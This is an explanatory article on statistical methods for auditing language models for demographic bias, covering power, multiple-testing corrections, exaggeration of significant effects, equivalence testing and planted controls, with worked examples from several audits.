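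*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of a mixed-effects model. The random terms in such a model need care, because the paper's first attempt used the wrong ones. Accounting for clusters does not always change the conclusion. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), the ICC of 837 responses was 0.27 for prompts and 0.19 for countries, and the main result remained highly significant under three different choices of random terms.

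### Stating the detectable effect in advance

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published the minimum detectable effects of their audit protocol, *Qistas*, before testing any model. The protocol checks whether models treat social, regional and religious groups alike, and its first version covers Iraq.

| Planned test | Size | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers about two groups | 100 pairs | d_z of 0.32 |
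| The same, within one subject area | 40 pairs | d_z of 0.52 |
| Stereotyped guesses when the facts are missing | 60 questions | 66% to 72% of guesses, against 50% by chance |
| Refusals of matched requests | 50 pairs | An 84:16 split among 15 discordant pairs |

The first two figures allow for clustering. Each template that appears in both standard and Iraqi Arabic supplies two pairs, and Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume an ICC of 0.3, so the design effect is 1.3. Without this adjustment, the first figure would be 0.28.

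Because of these calculations, the researchers raised the number of pairs for refusals from 30 to 50. With 30 pairs, nine of them discordant, the test could have detected only a split of 91:9 or wider. Even with 50 pairs, 15 of them discordant, the smallest detectable split is 84:16, a raw gap of about 20 percentage points. If the true gap were ten points, the test would miss it about four times in five. The protocol requires every null result to be reported with the effect that the test could have detected, which lets readers see this limit. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, it allows an interval but no test.

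### More items, names, wordings or repeats

For one model, the random terms also show where extra calls would help. If every résumé, name and wording appears equally often, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

s²_item gap / I + 2s²_name / J + s²_wording gap / W + 2s²_run / R

where I is the number of résumés, J the number of names per group, W the number of wordings and R the number of calls per group. Suppose the four standard deviations are 0.1, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.1 rating points. These values are invented, and the three designs below each use 7,200 calls.

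| Résumés | Names per group | Wordings | Runs of each prompt | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| 60 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| 600 | 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.030 |

In the third design, each résumé appears with only six names from each group, in one wording each. Of the three designs, only this one would reliably detect a gap of 0.05 points. Running every prompt in the first design 100 times instead of ten would raise the number of calls to 72,000 but leave the standard error at 0.033.

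Repeats of the same prompt usually add little because they resemble one another. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on the main benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) explains more generally that, for a fixed number of calls, new items and repeats reduce the ordinary noise in an average equally, but only new items reduce the error from variation between items. Repeats do help with quantities that depend on squared noise.

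Repeated answers are also worthwhile when an auditor can't obtain more items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied comparisons between models on fixed sets of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty, so most of the remaining noise comes from the models' inconsistency. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using the same number of calls on ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2 points.

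Miller argues that setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeats because it can increase the variation between items. In his true-or-false example, unlimited repeats at the normal temperature leave a variance of 1/12, compared with 1/4 at temperature zero.

The best use of a budget varies between tasks, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every factor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the pilot results supported adding new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls. On a safety test where language models judged other models' responses, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead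 of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would have taken 120 times as many calls as the original design and lowered the error by only another 5%.

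## How do many tests produce false or exaggerated findings?

A 5% significance threshold limits false alarms in a single test, but audits usually run more than one. Suppose an audit covers five models, three tasks and two wordings, and records two outcomes. Each time, it compares women with men and makes all six pairwise comparisons among four racial groups, for seven comparisons in total. The audit therefore runs 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 420 tests. If no model had any bias, about 21 of them would still be significant by chance.

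Some published audits run hundreds of tests. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, uses 168 just to compare ways of reducing the bias. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 tests on whether four models' exam answers in 18 subjects changed with the sex, ethnicity or migrant type of a persona. Only five were significant, although a 5% threshold would allow an average of 36 false positives if personas had no effect. This may be because McNemar's test can produce fewer false positives than its threshold allows when few answers change. Its exact version can't reach significance at the 5% level when five or fewer answers change.

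With a 5% significance threshold, the expected number of false alarms is at most 5% of the tests without a true effect, even if the tests are related. If there is no true effect in any of m independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 51% for 14 tests and over 99% for 100.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an auditor tests five models and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant.

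The Bonferroni procedure divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/5 = 0.01, and one result passes.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on. It stops at the first failure, here the third p-value, and every larger p-value fails too, so two results pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives the smallest p-value a limit of 1 × 0.05/5, the next smallest 2 × 0.05/5, and so on. It starts with the largest p-value and works down until it finds one within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values pass. Here, three of the five results pass.

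| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass |
| 0.012 | 0.01, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.02, pass |
| 0.021 | 0.01, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.03, pass |
| 0.045 | 0.01, fail | 0.025, fail | 0.04, fail |
| 0.20 | 0.01, fail | 0.05, fail | 0.05, fail |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false finding among all the tests. Holm finds everything Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is its simplicity.

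Benjamini-Hochberg limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of findings that are false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proved this for independent tests. In one of the paper's simulations, with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni found 42% of the effects and Benjamini-Hochberg found 65%. The paper also reanalysed a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.013.

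Some findings that pass this correction may still be false. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), 77 of 166 tests passed. At a 5% rate of false findings, about four of those 77 could be false, and the procedure can't identify which.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if each test measures the wrong thing. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines a common rule for finding bias against combined identities, which flags a group if the model's ratings of it are further from the reference group's than its ratings of either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference by Pythagoras's theorem, so the rule flags Muslim women even though combining the identities has no extra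 effect. In 150 artificial datasets with no interaction between identities, the rule falsely flagged an average of 66 of 738 groups. The paper's own method, which measures departures from the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. But when the researchers rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, their method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets, four times the intended rate.

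### Which tests belong together

All three procedures depend on how many tests the auditor counts as one family. In the fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues, ten models had a significant racial gap before correction. Bonferroni across all fourteen lowers the threshold to 0.0036, so the gaps for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) are no longer significant. Holm gives the same result. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, only Gemini's gap would lose significance, because Grok's p-value is the ninth smallest and is below the limit of 0.032 for that rank. An employer who had already chosen Grok for other reasons could treat its result as a single test, which needs no correction.

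Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that whether to correct for multiple tests should depend on the claim being made. A researcher who would announce that "some model is biased" if any of fourteen tests reached significance has fourteen chances to be wrong and should correct for them, while a researcher who makes a separate claim about each model should not. This is reasonable as long as nobody selects among the results, for example by writing a summary that mentions only the models with significant gaps.

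Audits differ in which tests they correct together. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* treats all its tests as one family because the false discovery rate describes everything a paper reports. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) also corrects up to 90 comparisons together. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* corrects only for the number of pairs within each kind of persona, which leaves two of its five results significant. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does not correct jointly across its models, metrics and nine domains, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

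Correcting for more tests can make a finding lose statistical significance even when its data don't change. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, expanded the set of tests it corrected together from 24 to 34 combinations of model, task and condition. The same four results remained significant, but the weakest had a corrected p-value of 0.0416. Seven more tests with no effect would have pushed it above 0.05. An auditor should therefore decide which tests to correct together before seeing the results.

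### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

Suppose a model's true gap is 0.5 percentage points and the audit's standard error is also 0.5 points. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.98 points, from zero, so even the smallest significant estimate is almost twice the true gap. Only about 17% of such audits reach significance, and the gaps they report average about 1.25 points, or 2.5 times the true gap.

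Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. Their formulas give these values for a standard error of 0.5 points:

| True gap in points | Audits reaching significance | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |
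| 1.0 | 52% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 12 times | 28% |

In a study of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The standard error of this difference was 3.3 points, and research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is far below one point. If the real difference were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result would exaggerate it by a factor of 25 on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

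Calculating Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors requires a guess about the true effect, so these calculations can't correct a published estimate. Lakens (2025) points out in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that Gelman himself later described their value as rhetorical, although the original article recommended doing them before and after collecting data.

Correcting for many tests makes the exaggeration worse, because only larger estimates pass a stricter threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the estimate in the first example would have to exceed 1.74 points. Fewer than 1% of audits would find the gap, and those that did would overstate it by a factor of about 3.8.

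### An automated search for hidden biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. They studied seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 inputs per task. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes features that might affect a decision, such as gender or formal writing. It does not see the audited model's answers.
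2. Another model writes two versions of each input, one that promotes the feature and one that diminishes it. A third model rejects features whose edits change something else as well.
3. The audited model judges the original inputs, and the pipeline drops any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The audited model judges the paired versions. The pipeline drops features that the model cites in more than 30% of discordant pairs, and applies McNemar's test to the rest.
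5. Testing begins with 200 inputs and adds more in stages.

Testing repeatedly as data accumulate also creates false alarms. An auditor who tested at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first significant result would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. The pipeline avoids this with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, which start very strict and gradually relax. If 80 features enter testing, for example, a feature needs a z of 4.8 to pass at the halfway point, compared with the Bonferroni threshold of 3.4 with all the data. The pipeline also drops features with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules cut model calls by about a third.

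The search found 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. It also found preferences for formal writing and English proficiency in loan applications. Some of the 52 findings overlap because several features tested the same preference with different edits, such as changing the pronouns or the first name.

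Arcuschin and colleagues tested about 1,200 combinations of feature, model and task, so an uncorrected 5% threshold could have produced about 60 false findings. They applied a Bonferroni correction separately within each of the 21 model-task pairs. If the tests are valid, the expected number of false findings across all 21 is about one.

Only 35 of the 52 biases have 95% intervals that exclude zero, despite the strict correction, because the researchers tested the pairs with McNemar's test but calculated the intervals as if the two versions had gone to unrelated applicants. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority loan applicants was 6.0 points, with a published interval from 2.7 to 9.3. The p-value from the paired test was below one in a trillion, which implies an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6. The other 17 biases are therefore not failed findings, even though their published intervals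 include zero.

The strict rules that Arcuschin and colleagues use inflate the effect sizes they report, because a borderline effect passes only when chance enlarges its estimate. Stopping early also inflates the sizes, because a test is more likely to stop when its estimate happens to be high. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because the rules suppress borderline detections, but that makes only the number of biases a lower bound.

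A follow-up experiment also shows that features flagged by a search do not always have larger effects than those it misses. The researchers rewrote the edits three times for nine hiring features and tested them all on Gemma 3 12B, without filtering or early stopping. The four features that the search had flagged, mostly in other models, had an average effect of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the five it had not flagged.

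### Confirmation on fresh inputs

A search of this kind can show that certain edits changed a particular model's decisions on a particular set of inputs, but not why. For instance, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which could reflect a preference for language skills or for an ethnic group. In a small follow-up on four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points and French by at most 2.0, which suggests the preference is for an ethnic group. But none of those results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

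The pipeline also selected the biases and measured their sizes with the same data. When repeated with five random seeds, the loan search found a gender bias every time and a preference for minority ethnicity twice. All five runs used the same pool of applications, so they show how stable the search is but not whether the biases extend to other applicants.

A held-out confirmation set solves both problems. The auditor sets aside some inputs, searches the rest, and then tests only the shortlisted features on the held-out inputs. If a search through 90 features yields a shortlist of five, the Bonferroni threshold for confirmation is 0.01 instead of 0.0006. The new estimates are also not exaggerated if the auditor reports all five.

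A confirmation study must be large enough to detect the true effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how an inflated first result leads researchers to plan a second trial that is too small, which then appears to refute the first. The same can happen in audits. With 6% of pairs discordant, an auditor who believed the inflated gap of 1.25 points would plan about 3,000 pairs. If the true gap were 0.5 points, that study would detect it only 20% of the time.

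### Undisclosed choices and preregistration

Corrections for multiple testing cover only the tests that an auditor reports. An auditor also chooses the prompt, the exclusions, the names and the outcome, and four such choices with two options each allow sixteen analyses. Someone who tries several and publishes the most striking one has run many tests, even if the paper contains just one. An auditor may also make these choices without intending to mislead. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) notes that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and one that stresses safety are both defensible ways to have a model label social data, but they give very different results.

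Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. Alseelawi and Aljumaily registered four hypotheses for their Iraqi audit, including that models refuse requests in Iraqi Arabic more often than the same requests in standard Arabic. They also fixed the families of tests for Holm's correction and promised to disclose any departure from the plan publicly. They will run every model twice and count a hypothesis as supported only if both runs reject the null after correction. This protects against variation between a model's runs, but not against an unusual set of items, because both runs use the same items. It also reduces power. If each run had an independent 80% chance of detecting an effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

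When several analyses are equally reasonable, an auditor can run them all. This is called a multiverse analysis, or a specification curve when the estimates are plotted in order of size. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) produces a similar spread of estimates by giving one dataset to AI agents with different analytic preferences. The useful results for an audit are the range of the gaps and how many have the same direction. Agreement between the analyses shows that the result does not depend on one analytic choice, but it does not count as repeated confirmation because they all use the same data.

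### Does strict correction hide small effects?

Some statisticians reject these corrections. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) cites the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who wrote in 1990 that multiple comparisons need no adjustments. Their case is strongest when every test has low statistical power. Suppose each of 100 tests measures a true gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.5. About 17 would reach significance without correction, but on average fewer than one would with Bonferroni, so an auditor might report no bias even though every gap is real.

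Switching to a milder correction helps only a little. In simulated comparisons of AI systems with yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the power to detect the best system was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg. Most of the shortfall in power was due to the data rather than the correction.

Greenland reviews Rubin's argument and agrees with it, but recommends hierarchical models as an alternative to correcting fully for multiple tests or not correcting at all. These models pull each estimate towards the average of the others, and they pull the noisiest estimates the most. This reduces both exaggeration and false alarms, and it does not discard a small effect merely because one test missed a threshold.

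The objection does not justify reporting the 17 significant results as 17 biased cases, since their estimated sizes would still be about 2.5 times too large. But 17 is far more than the five that chance would produce, so the results together contain evidence that no single test provides, and a joint test can use it. Correction is appropriate for deciding which gaps to call real, but a gap that does not survive it, such as the racial gap in ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran found, is still an estimate. Auditors should therefore publish every estimate with its interval and uncorrected p-value, including those that do not survive correction, so that readers can apply the correction that suits their own question.

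## What would show that a bias is absent or negligible?

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real, because the audit may have been too small to detect it. To show that a bias is negligible, an auditor has to rule out every gap large enough to matter, which requires a different test and often more data.

Researchers in other fields often skip this step. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as a sign that no effect existed, and that only 4% to 8% discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, tested whether the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics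 journals could rule out effects larger than "small" on Cohen's scale. Depending on the version of the test, 36% to 63% of the estimates could not.

### Two one-sided tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a gap is exactly zero. An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin, Δ, fixed beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. Anything below Δ counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least Δ in one direction or the other, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, so an audit with too little data will not show that the gap is negligible.

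Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests:

z_L = (gap + Δ) / SE and z_U = (gap − Δ) / SE

At the 5% level, the data rule out a gap of −Δ or lower if z_L is above 1.645, and a gap of +Δ or higher if z_U is below −1.645. The audit must pass both tests to declare equivalence. The true gap can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

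An audit passes both tests exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and it is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had a racial gap of −0.14 percentage points, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.18. With a margin of 0.5 points, z_L is 2.0 and z_U is −3.6, so the model passes. The table applies two margins to four of the models they audited. The margins are illustrative, and the 90% intervals are approximated from the published 95% intervals.

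| Model | Gap in points | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within ±0.5? | Within ±1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.43 to +0.15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.66 to −0.04 | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.86 to +2.38 | Yes | No | No |

With a margin of 0.5 points, the result for Claude 3 Haiku is inconclusive because the audit shows neither that a gap exists nor that any gap is negligible. With a margin of one point, Gemma's gap is both real and negligible.

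Lakens's formula also gives the sample size, which is about 8.56 × V/Δ² pairs for 80% power if the true gap is zero. Here V is the variance of the differences within pairs and Δ is the margin. With 6% of pairs discordant, a margin of one point requires about 5,100 pairs and a margin of half a point about 20,600. If the true gap is half a point, even the one-point margin requires about 14,800 pairs, because the test must distinguish the gap from a margin only half a point away.

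Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a similar formula with 6.18 in place of 8.56. For two compressed versions of a model that disagree on 17.7% of test items, Singh calculates that a margin of two percentage points requires 2,730 items for 80% power. But the estimate can fall outside either boundary of the margin, and 6.18 accounts for only one, so the true power with 2,730 items is about 60%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,800 items.

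Some researchers prefer to weigh the evidence for a gap of exactly zero. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) presents Bayes factors for this purpose. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a gap of zero with how well they fit a range of other gaps, so the result depends on the range the researcher chooses.

### Choosing and defending a margin

Almost any two groups can pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tests whether a detector of fake speech is equally accurate for speakers of different genders, ages and regions, using a strict 99% interval and a margin of two percentage points. A pass shows only that the differences are below two points, although the paper describes it as reflecting "a genuine absence of group-dependent effects". GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of 2.12 points would fall just outside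 that margin.

A margin is easier to defend if it comes from outside the study's own data. For back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a margin of 9 millimetres, the change at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or affected people for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, which stops researchers from choosing a convenient margin.

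A replication can take its margin from the original study. In the "small telescopes" approach, the margin is the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* explains that ruling out such an effect shows that the original study was too small to be convincing, though it doesn't prove that there is no effect. When researchers have no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a poor choice for a bias audit because auditors with smaller budgets could count larger biases as negligible.

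Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, show why researchers should choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data. If a 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, a researcher who then chooses a margin of 0.51 will find equivalence. A researcher who always chooses the margin this way will always find equivalence.

Fixing a margin in advance doesn't make it reasonable, though. In two large trials, the blood-thinning drug ximelagatran met its planned margin of two percentage points against an older drug. Advisers to the US drug regulator judged the margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. The same regulator accepted a claim about an inhaled insulin even though the company had set no margin, because a standard margin for insulins already existed.

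### A claim about rating and ranking

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) offers an explanation for why audits of the same models disagree. Models favoured minority claimants when rating requests for money one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

The benchmark uses 75 handwritten appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Lukk added names that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated the appeals from 1 to 5, ranked them in sets of up to five, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each set.

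Black claimants received ratings 0.09 points higher than White claimants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic claimants 0.06 points higher and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below White claimants, but this difference was not significant, and Lukk found no effect for Black claimants. The evidence for a reversal between ratings and rankings is clear only for Asian claimants.

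The money task suggested that obvious tests hide bias. When the appeals in a set differed only in the names, the median model always split the money equally. When the stories also differed, which disguised the test, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of this increase could be noise from the differences between stories, because the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap. Both gaps are small compared with the extra $469 that claimants received when outside events, rather than their own choices, had caused their need.

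### The test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each area, they paired each of twelve *AgentFairBench* profiles with 40 names, five for every combination of race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four. The study took 40,726 requests, including the side experiments.

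The main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That is no sign of a reversal, but the interval includes one of the size Lukk reported. The choice of group also weakens the test, because Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black claimants.

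The full plan had 36 contrasts, covering four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men) across three areas and three response formats. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Because non-significant results can't show that the gaps are small, Vohra and Ravikiran added equivalence tests, with the effects from the aid study as margins. The table shows their results for Black and White applicants in hiring. The bound is the end of the 90% interval further from zero.

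| Format | Gap | Bound | Margin | p-value of the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Ranking, first 150 sets | +0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | 0.325 |
| Ranking, all 750 sets | +0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.013 |

Vohra and Ravikiran added the last 600 sets after seeing the first result, which can make a test too lenient. But the new sets alone give a gap of 0.005 positions, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.045 to +0.055. That also fits inside the margin, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the data they had already seen. Positive values favour Black applicants, so 0.052 is the limit on an advantage for them. The limit on a penalty is smaller, about 0.036 positions.

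This result is narrower than the paper's claim to have bounded "any" ranking penalty in hiring. The margin came from Asian claimants, but the test compared Black applicants with White ones, so the result doesn't exclude a penalty for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran also treated the 40 names as fixed when calculating the interval. An analysis that allowed for variation between names gave a much wider interval for the new sets, but they set that analysis aside because it could not separate that variation from race.

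It remains open whether bias in the lending and triage rankings is absent or negligible. The standard errors were 0.047 positions for lending and 0.083 for triage, so the 90% intervals would extend 0.077 and 0.137 positions to each side of the estimates. Intervals that wide would have failed the test for negligible bias even if the estimates had been exactly zero.

It is also unclear why the results differ from Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that part of the original reversal may come from forcing models to rank candidates without ties. When they ran the original aid appeals on their five models, they found a penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants. Both are in the same direction as the published effects, but both intervals include zero.

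The margins are effect sizes from another study and don't reflect a judgement about harm. The rating result shows that the advantage in hiring is probably smaller than the one in the aid study, but an advantage of 0.08 points might still be harmful.

### Planted controls

A fault in the analysis can also produce a gap near zero with a narrow interval, for example if the code mixes up the group labels. To guard against this, an auditor can insert a disparity of known size into the data and check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four such disparities in the triage rankings, with these results in standard deviations:

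| Planted | Recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis recovered the largest disparity almost exactly and underestimated the next by about a quarter. It could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The disputed ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is about 0.06 standard deviations, so the controls show that the analysis works but not that it can detect an effect that small. The controls also come from triage, where the rankings were much less precise than in the enlarged hiring sample.

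Planting disparities in the rankings can't show whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. A stronger control would plant the effect in a model. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether models can report changes to their own internal computation. Eight models did no better than chance, but one that Ferrara had trained to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly, which showed that the method could detect the ability. An auditor could similarly train a model to favour one group, but the planted preference would have to be as small as the bias in dispute.

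### Is the small advantage in ratings real?

Before correction, the hiring rating gap of 0.047 points, or 0.04 standard deviations, was barely significant. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that readers could take it as a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants, and several results support this reading. Four of the five models showed a gap in the same direction. In lending, the gap was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002. That is above the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 36 tests, 0.0014, but it would have passed if the twelve rating contrasts had been corrected as a separate family.

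Two other audits found differences in the same direction. Lukk found higher ratings for Black claimants. In *AgentFairBench*, names that signalled a White man had the lowest average scores in all four hiring results that remained significant after correction, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

This evidence is less independent than it looks, because the five models rated the same profiles under the same names, and Vohra and Ravikiran took those profiles from *AgentFairBench*. The advantage doesn't extend to triage, where the rating gap was 0.003 points with an interval from −0.015 to +0.021. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning switched on, the hiring gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but the new interval, −0.071 to +0.088, still includes 0.075.

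On balance, a small advantage in hiring and lending ratings is more likely than none. It did not appear in the yes-or-no hiring decisions.

### Faults that can hide or create a gap

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects is uncertain, so Vohra and Ravikiran conclude only that the effect of position is comparable to or larger than the demographic effects. If an audit lists one group first more often, the position effect could be mistaken for bias or could cancel out a real bias.

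Models can also recognise a test. The models Vohra and Ravikiran studied usually did so when the profiles in a set differed only in the names. Lukk suggests that recognition may explain the equal splits of money, but also considers that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or that equal treatment is the correct response to identical appeals.

The tied rankings of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood suggest that models treat otherwise identical profiles equally, whatever the irrelevant detail. Lukk argues that this behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals gave different causes of need. That comparison is weaker, because the cause of need is a reason to give different amounts. Under either explanation, equal results on otherwise identical profiles are not evidence of fairness between candidates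 who differ in relevant ways.

Vohra and Ravikiran found another fault in their own audit. With one reworded instruction, Black applicants appeared to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than White applicants. But this part of the audit paired each profile with only some of the names, and the rule for assigning them had linked names to profiles. For example, if an auditor gives a profile every twelfth name from a repeating list of 40, the profile only ever receives the same ten names, because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4. If the list cycles through four races, all ten names signal the same race.

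As a result, the profiles with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 points under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same profiles, the apparent effect of −0.32 shrank to −0.01. The same fault could hide a bias if the disfavoured group happened to have the stronger profiles. Auditors should check that the groups have equally strong profiles in every subset they analyse, including those that show no gap.

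### How to word the finding

"The model shows no racial bias" is too broad a conclusion for any of these tests. Lakens recommends stating the margin in any abstract that reports equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them. Singh proposes that researchers making such claims also report the required sample size and release the output for every item, so that others can test a stricter margin.

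Singh also recommends reporting how many individual answers changed, which corresponds to the flip rate in a bias audit. In 128 of 145 comparisons where two models had identical accuracy, the models answered different sets of items correctly.

A suitable statement for the hiring rankings would be: "Five models ranked twelve hiring profiles under 40 names, with ties allowed. Black applicants placed an average of 0.008 positions ahead of White applicants (90% interval −0.036 to +0.052). This rules out an average difference of 0.067 positions, the margin we took from an earlier audit before collecting the final 600 sets. We did not test equivalence for other racial groups."

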